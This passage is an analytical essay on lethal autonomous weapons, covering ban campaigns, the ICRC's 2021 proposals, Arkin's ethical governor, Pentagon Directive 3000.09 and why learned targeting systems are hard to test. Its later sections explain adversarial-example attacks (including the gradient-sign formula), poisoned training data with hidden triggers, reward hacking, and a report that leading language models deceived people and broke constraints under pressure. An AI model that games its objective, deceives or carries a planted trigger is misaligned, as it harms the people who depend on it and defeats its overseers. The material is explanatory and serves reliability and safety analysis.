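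In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, to press for a ban before the weapons spread. Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council the following month. Although he had given one of the clearest statements of the unconditional view, he asked only for a pause, so that states could debate the matter "before we proceed to a world where machines are given the power", as he said in a statement reproduced by Lawfare. The campaign wanted more than a pause but still endorsed his recommendations, according to its *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics*. A moratorium was acceptable both to those who wanted better machines first and to those who hoped it would become permanent.

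States began talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. That year Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* extended the case beyond the laws of war to human rights, including the right to life and the principle of dignity. Some governments also took up the dignity argument, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

In July 2015, Russell and other researchers published an open letter calling for a ban and warning of an arms race in weapons that would be cheap to mass-produce. By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers signed it, including almost all the leaders of the field, as did nearly 27,000 other people. The researchers wanted a ban because they feared what these weapons would do if they worked, rather than because they expected the technology to fail. Campaigners had been saying that autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, but Russell's colleagues in robotics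 gave him an estimate of "18 months, tops".

The reasons for the demand had changed more than the demand itself, though the older reasons persisted. About three years later, the Scientific American editorial *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* objected that existing AI could not read people's intentions and that swarms of small drones could devastate crowded areas. Better software would answer the first objection but make the swarms more dangerous. According to the editorial, the campaign's ban would exempt defensive systems that fire automatically at incoming warheads, so the demand had exceptions from the start.

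Campaigners still disagree about which reason to lead with. The full title of *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* ends with "Put Human Dignity First". Russell appeals to self-interest instead, but this has not had much success. After his Geneva talk, he found himself popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

### The Red Cross position of 2021

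The ICRC had called for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 without saying whether they should be law. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new binding rules. These would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons by requiring human supervision and restricting their targets, their area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies use them.

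The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would write the worry about immature technology into law. It would cover any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ICRC is particularly concerned about learning systems that are opaque or keep learning in use, because neither a commander nor a reviewing lawyer could reasonably determine whether such a weapon was lawful.

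The ICRC's test is in one respect stricter than those most advocates of waiting have proposed, because a weapon whose choices nobody could explain would stay banned even if it did well in trials. But if researchers learned to explain and predict a system's behaviour, it would become lawful without any change to the treaty. The ICRC did not say how to measure "sufficiently", so it faces the same difficulty as the advocates of waiting in deciding how much is enough.

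The ICRC bases the ban on targeting people partly on ethics, so no improvement in the technology would lift it. It argues that machines, unlike people, have no moral responsibility for their actions, regardless of a weapon's "sophistication". It also argues on legal grounds that people surrender, get wounded or stop fighting in too many ways for a general target profile to capture, and that any of these may happen between a weapon's launch and its strike. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. That wording allows for the possibility that a future machine could avoid this risk, but the ethical objection would still apply.

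The proposed rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people but still allow them, within limits, to attack a tank and kill its crew. If it is wrong for a soldier to die because a sensor reading matched a profile, it is hard to see why it becomes acceptable when the soldier is inside a tank. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but says they are most acute when people are the target. The distinction is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a tank is a military objective by its nature, while a person's status depends on what he or she is doing. The treaty against anti-personnel landmines also offers a precedent for banning weapons that their victims set off.

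The ICRC also said that, as far as it knew, nobody was yet using such weapons against people, apart from landmines. That was already in doubt. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters the year before, though the word "remotely" leaves it unclear whether an operator approved the attacks.

Paul Scharre of CNAS told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC's position was nuanced and that many states would probably be guided by it. Campaigners welcomed it in Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, although it would permit weapons that some of them oppose. The ICRC (2026) still calls for binding prohibitions and restrictions. During the Geneva conference of November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a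 legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But a state can want such an agreement without accepting that machines must never target people.

### If the machine killed fewer civilians

If soldiers capturing a town would kill 100 civilians and autonomous weapons would kill 60, a ban on the weapons would lead to 40 more civilian deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers. Lin and colleagues hoped so too, and Heyns accepted part of the case. Heyns also mentioned an argument that states might one day have a duty to use the more careful machine, just as some human rights groups had urged armies to use precision bombs where they had them. A post on Lawfare, a website about national security law, objected to *Losing Humanity* on similar grounds, arguing that a pre-emptive ban could erode distinction and proportionality, the principles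 it was meant to protect.

Asaro replies that an army can have the benefit without handing over the decision. If software recognises civilians better than soldiers do, it can advise a soldier, who then decides whether to fire. If soldiers kill civilians out of fear, the army can let them operate the weapon from a safe distance. This might save all 40 people in the town. It would save fewer if the enemy jammed the radio link, if a person could not decide fast enough, or if operators often overruled good advice. In those cases, a supporter of the ban has to accept some additional deaths.

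The ICRC objects to comparing soldiers with machines. It argues that people are responsible for attacks in both cases, so the proper comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who use a weapon without knowing its specific target. It expects the second group to have more trouble obeying the law. This prediction is reasonable, but in this reply the ICRC rejects the premise that the machine would kill only 60 civilians and does not address what should follow if it did.

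Fewer civilian deaths in each battle may not mean fewer overall. Heyns shared the worry that safer soldiers make wars easier to start, and Russell warned that autonomous weapons might be used more often, by different parties and in less clear-cut situations. Two operations that kill 60 civilians each are worse than one that kills 100. But nobody has measured this effect for autonomous weapons, and the same objection applies to remotely piloted drones, which also keep their operators safe. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) argues that the case for the more humane machine tends to rest on an idealised picture of war. It also argues that automated killing erodes moral restraint by dehumanising both its targets and those who carry it out. If so, the toll per operation might not stay at 60, because that figure assumes the army will continue to want to spare civilians.

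Heyns's own argument does not depend on these predictions. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, it remains wrong when the machine saves lives. The objection therefore does not refute the dignity argument, but it leaves a serious problem, because the 40 civilians had dignity too and most of them would surely have preferred to live. Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that philosophers have also criticised the reliance on dignity itself. Dignity is a good reason to prefer a human decision when the numbers are close or uncertain, but it is much harder to accept as a reason to let thousands of people die.

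In the legal argument, the claim that machines judge badly would lose most of its force if their attacks regularly spared people whom soldiers would have killed. But a lower death toll would not prove that each attack was proportionate, since 60 deaths may still be excessive for a town of little military value. Asaro's claim that the law requires a person to decide would also hold, at least until states changed the law. They would have a motive to change it, because the rules on distinction and proportionality exist largely to protect civilians.

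Russell's argument holds up best against this objection, which assumes a careful army trying to spare civilians. He is worried about the same technology in the hands of someone who wants to kill them. A drone that confuses people with lamp posts is a poor tool for a massacre. Every improvement in recognition, navigation, battery life and price would make it more effective, so the progress that would satisfy those who want to wait makes Russell's case stronger.

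But a ban on small anti-personnel drones would also deny them to a careful army, and some civilians might die as a result. Russell has to show that the massacres the ban prevented would have killed more people. That depends on whether the ban would keep the drones away from people who would use them for mass murder, and he himself expects a ban limited to small weapons to create a black market.

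## The case for fielding learning systems now, with testing and human judgment

People who want armed forces to use learning systems now point out that an army that keeps machine learning out of its weapons still has to rely on soldiers who are tired, frightened or angry, some of whom harm civilians. They argue that testing can find most of a machine's faults before it enters service, and that commanders can keep it to tasks it does well. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the moral argument in a 2009 book. The Pentagon has had a procedure for approving such weapons since 2012.

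### Robots compared with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gave six reasons to expect that robots could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for a clearer view when a soldier might shoot first. Designers can build robots without fear or anger. Robots may carry better sensors, including radar that sees through walls, and may combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. They can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to read new information as confirming what they already expect. Arkin thought this tendency may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report any abuses it recorded, and its presence might deter some of them.

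The last benefit requires only a camera, so an army could get it from an unarmed robot. The point about expectations is also weaker for learning systems, because a classifier trained mostly on hostile aircraft may tend to label aircraft hostile, much as a nervous crew would.

To show how far soldiers fall short, Arkin relied on a 2006 Surgeon General's Office survey of American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, a figure Lin and colleagues also cited. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as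 likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

The finding about anger supports Arkin, since robots do not get angry. But the survey counted needless property damage, and hitting or kicking someone, as mistreatment. It did not measure how often soldiers killed civilians unlawfully, or compare soldiers with robots. A robot would prevent killings that come from rage or revenge, but it would prevent those that come from mistaken identity only if it also recognised people better than soldiers do.

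Arkin was convinced that robots could outperform soldiers, but he listed telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remained and wrote that it was too early to know whether the research would succeed. He later supported a moratorium. He said in *Potential and Peril*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that weapons should not enter service if they "can't do as well as human fighters". In the same article, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, called the technology brittle and said the battlefield was the last place to put systems trained on data. The two men disagreed about what machines might become. Arkin's argument does not by itself justify fielding existing systems, because anyone who wants to field one must also show that it is good enough.

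### A component that blocks unlawful fire

Arkin did not leave robots to work out the law of war from examples. With money from the US Army, his laboratory designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it handles a proposed attack:

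1. The governor turns sensor readings and intelligence reports into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is near a hospital". If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it may not fire.
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.
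3. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires force against this target. If there is none, the robot holds its fire.
4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to disable the target with little harm to civilians. The robot fires only if that harm is proportionate to the target's military importance.

The group tested the governor in a simulator. In one trial, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in an area where it was allowed to attack. The drone's controller proposed to fire, but the governor blocked the attack because it had a rule against attacking near cultural landmarks and treated the cemetery as one. Because the rule protected the place rather than the mourners, it would not have applied if they had gathered at a farmhouse.

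Nothing that happens in the field can loosen the robot's prohibitions, and changing those that encode the law of war requires special two-key permission. Arkin does let the robot adapt its behaviour through a number he calls guilt, though he stresses that the robot would feel nothing. After each strike, the number rises if the robot finds more harm than it predicted. Criticism from operators can raise it too. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first, then the others. At the maximum, it can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed the mission.

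In one simulated mission the maximum was 100. The robot dropped a guided bomb, expecting no harm to civilians, but killed two and badly damaged a building. Its guilt rose by

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The two deaths counted for one point each. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed added 50, and excess damage to buildings added 25. The multiplier was 0.75 because the mission was of middling importance. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the method. But the multiplier gets smaller as a mission becomes more important, so the same two deaths would restrain the robot less in a battle the army badly wanted to win.

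The robot's guilt level can only rise during a mission unless an operator overrides it, so the robot can learn from its mistakes to use less force but never more. This restriction is sensible for any weapon that adapts in the field, and it would partly address the worry about systems that change after testing.

The design is weakest at its first step, identifying targets. Arkin and colleagues assumed that the robot could do this accurately, but acknowledged that in most situations this was beyond the state of the art. In a modern weapon, a trained classifier would probably identify the target, so the hand-written rules would act on the output of a learning system. If the classifier mistakes a farmer carrying a spade for a fighter, the robot will shoot him even if every later step works as designed.

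When Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* described the project, it was unclear when, or whether, the Pentagon would use the governor. Public opinion was also unfavourable. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), gave the results of an online survey whose typical respondent was an educated young man with a positive attitude to robots. Even in this group, 56 per cent disagreed with letting an autonomous robot take human life, and 69 per cent thought robots would make it easier to start wars. But 59 per cent wanted an autonomous robot to be able to refuse an order it found unethical, which is close to what the governor does.

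### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy relies on officials and tests instead of a conscience built into the weapon. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the original Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. It adds a flowchart, a list of ethical principles for AI and a working group that advises on reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the policy without imposing major new limits.

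The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve them, except for uses that the Pentagon considers familiar or less dangerous.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model | Yes |
| Supervised gun that guards a base by firing at attackers on foot | Yes, because the exception for defensive weapons covers only equipment as targets |
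| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No |
| Supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed boat from enemy drones | No |
| Missile that homes on a tank an operator has picked | No |
| Device that disables enemy equipment without physical force | No |

"Supervised" means an operator can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

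A weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

The first review mostly concerns plans. Officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of the risk to bystanders. The weapon must also be designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or to stop or ask for instructions. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. In the second review, officials check how the weapon performed in realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures, and whether engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. By then the legal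 review must be complete and someone must be watching for changes that could cause failures.

Semi-autonomous weapons must also be tested, even though they do not need the senior review. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and attack the weapon's software as an enemy would. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

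The directive sets no pass mark, and advocates of waiting have also struggled to supply one. Its goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it distinguishes from the lowest possible risk. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but doesn't state any.

The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets, so a person does not have to approve each one. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where to send a weapon and for how long. Because the commander has to know enough to decide well, the directive requires training in the weapon's limitations, controls that show which actions the operator performs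 and which the machine performs, and clear procedures for switching functions off. If a drone confuses tanks with tractors in snow, for example, its commander should know this before sending it over farmland in January. Many states and the Red Cross prefer a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which people must understand and direct each use of force.

### When the weapon changes

Retraining a drone's classifier changes the weapon. Under the directive, changes made after the initial operational tests require further testing to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. If the software enters a new operating state, testers may have to examine its behaviour in that state, and sometimes retest the whole weapon.

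A weapon must go through the senior review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the scope of its approval. This is more specific than "substantial" alone, but someone still has to decide where the scope ends. The military service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, so in practice the service makes the first judgment about its own product. It can ask the working group for advice.

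The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. If its weights change after every flight, each change may be too small to matter, but a hundred of them may produce a weapon that nobody has tested. The safest way to apply the directive would be to freeze the model during missions and treat each update as a new version. Updates may come often, because the directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Rapid reprogramming helps engineers fix faults quickly, but it gives testers more versions to check.

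Outsiders have little evidence of how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. The public record does not show whether the review discouraged dangerous proposals before they were submitted or the services designed their weapons to fit the exceptions.

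The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic argued that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. A defender of the directive would say that making them easier to develop is partly its purpose. A programme manager who knows what evidence the Pentagon will demand can plan for it from the start, and a weapon that goes through the process should be safer than one an army improvises during a war.

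### Faster adoption in 2026

In his statement of February 2026, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Under such terms, the government, not the supplier, decides whether a model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Requiring that a use be lawful also restricts the department less than it may appear to, because Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and a use that breached it might still be lawful.

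Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Adoption can mean software for maintenance or paperwork as well as weapons.

On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces by region or type of operation. It is meant to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. Despite its name, the command would therefore not deal only with autonomous weapons.

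Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the timetable on 2 December. The memo, dated 30 November, set these deadlines:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields in robotics.
- By 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers.
- By 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander.
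- By 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability.

Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. None of the deadlines Vincent reports is for testing. A single command could still make testing easier by gathering failure records now held by separate services, but it would also be under orders to build quickly.

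### The undefined standard and the testing budget

Critics object that the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment is too vague to restrain anyone. It "has lacked a clear definition", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). One officer might study a single vehicle for ten minutes before approving a strike, while another might release a hundred drones to search a district until evening. Both could say they had exercised appropriate judgment, and nothing in the directive's glossary would prove either wrong.

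Defenders can reply that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon. A sailor has no time to approve each shot at a missile that will arrive in seconds, while an operator watching a house may have hours. A single rule would either keep the ship's gun from firing in time or give the people in the house little protection. That is a good reason not to have a single rule, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish one for each kind of weapon, or at least examples of what has passed and failed. The draft bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would spell out some of what the phrase requires.

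The objection about testing is more serious, because much of the case for use depends on testing. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. Under the directive, this office oversees the standards for realistic tests, approves the plans for major weapons programmes, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards. The cut was only a request, and the services run their own tests. But a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to want it to pass, so a separate office's judgment is valuable.

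A bolder reply is that only fielding can make a learning system reliable. A test range has a limited supply of smoke, wreckage, jammers and decoys, and its staff can only guess what an enemy will invent next month. In war, a drone encounters real battlefield conditions every day, and engineers can retrain its software on the data it collects. Some of the evidence for this argument comes from cautious authors. The first-generation problem that Lin and colleagues described and Cummings's lessons from self-driving cars both suggest that some faults appear only in real use. If so, a system that armed forces keep in the laboratory until it is reliable may never be fielded, while rivals learn from using theirs.

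An army can field a learning system without letting it fire. It could put recognition software on a piloted drone, record what the software would have attacked and compare this with what the operator chose. The army would get much of the data while a person still made every decision. It would not learn how enemies respond to a weapon that attacks by itself, or how the weapon behaves without an operator to compare it with. There is therefore still some case for fielding systems that carry out the attack, but the case is much stronger for earlier steps such as finding and identifying targets.

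Data from battle is also hard to learn from. Retraining needs correct labels, and after a strike the army may never find out whether the dead man was a fighter. If it records him as a fighter because the weapon attacked him, retraining will reinforce any mistake. Someone has to investigate doubtful strikes, correct the records and check that the next version has improved. Under the directive, the testing office sets the standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. Cutting that office by two-thirds would therefore weaken the part of the Pentagon that defenders of fielding most need to make these systems reliable through use.

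## Whether a learned system can be shown reliable before it is used

People who want to wait until learning systems are reliable and people who want to field them now both rely on testing, but they disagree about how much a test can show. With most machines, engineers can reason from the cases they tested to those in between. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. A classifier that recognises a tank at 900 metres and at 1,100 metres will probably recognise it at 1,000, but this isn't guaranteed, and nobody can check it by reading the classifier's weights. A test of a learned system is therefore good evidence only about conditions much like those of the test, and in a war the enemy partly determines the conditions.

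### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the conditions it meets in use. Training an image classifier reduces its errors on the training pictures but does not guarantee accuracy on others. If most of the tanks in those pictures stood in forest and most of the tractors stood in fields, the classifier can score well by detecting trees. It will then do badly in a desert, even though the tanks are the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how testing can make this worse. Suppose engineers train a model on pictures from many climates but test it only in temperate parts of Europe, and fix each fault they find until the model works there. These changes may make it less accurate in the tropics, where they are not testing it.

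A classifier usually has no means of flagging an object unlike anything in its training data. It converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the labels it was trained on. If those labels are "tank", "lorry" and "tractor", it has to give a combine harvester one of the three, and it may label it a tank at 95 per cent. That figure reflects how far "tank" scored above the other two labels, not the chance that the object is a tank.

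### Inputs altered by an enemy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learning system misreads it. During training, the computer works out how to change the weights to reduce the error on a picture. An attacker can turn this calculation round by leaving the weights alone and changing the picture so that the error grows. The attacker looks for a change η that makes

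J(θ, x + η, y)

as large as possible without moving any pixel by more than a small amount ε. Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the weights, and J is the measure of error that training tried to reduce. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a quick approximate solution:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and makes each pixel brighter or darker by ε, whichever increases the error.

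Small changes work because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and a typical weight has a size of 0.01. Moving every value by 0.007, which is too little to see, can shift the score by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 7, which may easily be enough to change the label. The paper argues that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums to be vulnerable in this way. One network misread 89.4 per cent of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, though these changes were large enough to see.

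An army can't edit the image inside an enemy's camera, and a pattern computed to fool a classifier in one photograph may stop working when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) solved this problem by choosing a pattern that raises the classifier's average error over many simulated viewpoints. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern, and a classifier usually labeled it a rifle, even from different angles, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). An army could use the same method to hide a tank, or to paint a bus full of civilians so that a weapon attacks it.

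These attacks are easiest for someone who has the model's weights, and an army that launches thousands of drones will lose some of them intact. EFF noted in 2018 that attackers could also do fairly well without seeing inside the classifier. Ordinary camouflage also interferes with targeting. In a 2026 Air Force Times article, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Even a weapon tested against all known camouflage hasn't been tested against whatever the enemy will invent after examining a captured one.

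### Poisoned training data

Suppose an enemy slips 200 pictures of tanks with a white triangle on the turret, all labelled "lorry", into a training set of 100,000. Training reduces the error on these pictures as on the others, and the easiest way to do so is to treat a white triangle as the sign of a lorry. The classifier still recognises tanks without triangles, so it passes every test that contains no triangles. The enemy could then paint white triangles on its tanks on the morning of an attack, and the classifier would label them as lorries.

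It can take very few bad examples to corrupt a model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody knows whether a more harmful one would be as easy to plant. Armies that retrain their weapons on pictures from the battlefield are training them on what the enemy chose to show. Engineers can record where each picture came from and look for suspicious groups of pictures, but a trial of the finished model will reveal a trigger only if the testers happen to include it.

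### A high score for the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns points, including behaviour that the system's designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it. EFF described two cases, the boat that circled for bonus points and a program that played a Road Runner video game. The program learned to get its character killed on the first level because it could earn more points by repeating that level than by moving on to the second.

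A weapon could learn something similar. If a simulator counts a burning wreck as a new target each time something hits it, a simulated drone may learn to spend its missiles on wrecks. Testers who use the same simulator and the same score will then give the drone an excellent mark, and a higher one the better it exploits the mistake. They need a measure that wasn't used in training, such as officers watching recordings of the missions. The officers may still miss a trick they weren't expecting.

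Language models also have this problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which many leading models broke their constraints, or deceived people over several steps, when under pressure to achieve a result. Newer generations did not reliably do better.

### Tests that go out of date

Learning in the field makes earlier tests outdated, but a program's behaviour can also change while its weights stay frozen. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and these notes affect how the agents behave.

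Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of shipping for naval officers. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own inferences along with the sightings, without marking which is which, so the new officer may mistake an inference for a sighting. The agent's memory has changed how it behaves since the trials, but the software still has the same version number, so nothing in normal practice would prompt a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the tested behavior but would also erase the picture the agent is there to maintain.

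An army can prevent this failure more easily than the others by freezing the model's weights and clearing its notes between missions. This makes the system somewhat less useful, but the test results still apply. Even a frozen model can become outdated, because the enemy will buy new vehicles and repaint old ones.

### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a certain value of p would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely, testers who see one can rule that value out with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

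p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

A limit of one failure in 10,000 strikes is not especially strict. According to Air Force Times, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. At that pace, a system with that failure rate would fail about once every ten days.

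Running a classifier on 30,000 stored pictures costs little, but a test that requires firing a missile 30,000 times is very expensive. Pictures taken on the same flight may also not be independent trials. Suppose a drone takes 100 pictures on each of 300 flights, and the weather on each flight determines whether the classifier gets all 100 right or all 100 wrong. The testers then have 300 independent trials instead of 30,000, and if the classifier makes no errors, they have shown only that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. The pictures must also resemble the war in which the army will use the drone. If none of them contains smoke, testers would learn little about how the classifier performs in smoke, even from a million pictures. Strictly, the testers must start the count again after retraining, unless the engineers can show that the change was harmless, which is hard when they can't read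 the weights.

Other industries reach much lower failure rates than anyone could demonstrate in this way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions the American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same formula, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without an accident, which would take a thousand aircraft about 340 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers instead analyse the design part by part and duplicate the vital parts, so that an accident requires several unrelated failures. They could analyse little in a model's learned weights, and two copies of the same model will make the same mistake at the same moment. People's existing trust in other complicated machines is therefore not enough to justify trusting a learned system.

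### Rare fighters among many civilians

An accuracy figure can also mislead when a system is looking for something rare. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of fighters and 99 per cent of civilians, and an army uses it in a town of 20,000 people where 1 person in 200 is a fighter.

| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People in the town | 100 | 19,900 |
| People the classifier flags as fighters | 99 | 199 |

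The classifier flags 298 people, of whom 199 are civilians. It is wrong about two-thirds of the people it flags, even though it classifies 99 per cent of the people in the town correctly. On a stretch of front where half the people are fighters, the same classifier would be wrong about only 1 in 100 of those it flags. Working out how dangerous a recognition system is therefore requires knowing who it will be used on as well as how accurate it is.

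For civilians to make up only a tenth of the people flagged, the classifier could mislabel only about 1 civilian in 1,800, assuming it still found 99 fighters. Showing that it was this accurate would require testing it on about 5,400 different civilians in realistic surroundings, without a single mistake.

If the army acts only when two checks agree, the classifier flags about 98 fighters and 2 civilians, provided the checks are independent. A farmer carrying a spade looks much the same to the camera ten seconds later, and a second model with similar training may also mistake the spade for a rifle. An intercepted radio call would be a better second check because it is prone to different errors.

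### What military trials have found

Few performance figures for military systems are public, and most are old. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile that the sensor viewed from a slant. The testers then switched to a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate was 90 per cent.

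Simpson did not say how many trials there were. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the drop. But the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the test used only eight pictures, a program that was right 90 per cent of the time would score 25 per cent or less in only about one test in 40,000. The program's false confidence also matters for any weapon that fires when a score crosses a threshold, because a high threshold gives little protection when wrong answers also get high scores.

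Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up. Makers of driverless cars can respond to this kind of failure by taking more pictures of pedestrians from more angles. An air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, so researchers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial pictures. Those pictures help with variations the researchers have thought of.

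Project Maven is the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone video and satellite images. A week after its first combat trials began, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, summarised by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent and that of human analysts at 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The tests may have used different objects and pictures, so these figures don't show that Maven got worse after its first trials. They also don't separate tanks that Maven missed from lorries that it labelled as tanks, though the second kind of error is much more dangerous to civilians.

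Maven's record in Ukraine supports both sides. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that in February 2022 the software was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. American teams collected more satellite pictures and had the models retrained overnight. The software learned from the long column of vehicles heading for Kyiv and began to find Russian equipment. Engineers can evidently repair a distribution shift quickly if they have plenty of new pictures, which they had because so many tanks were on one road. But they found the problem by using the software in a war. People were then passing its findings on as information, whereas a weapon firing by itself would have acted on its first mistakes by launching missiles.

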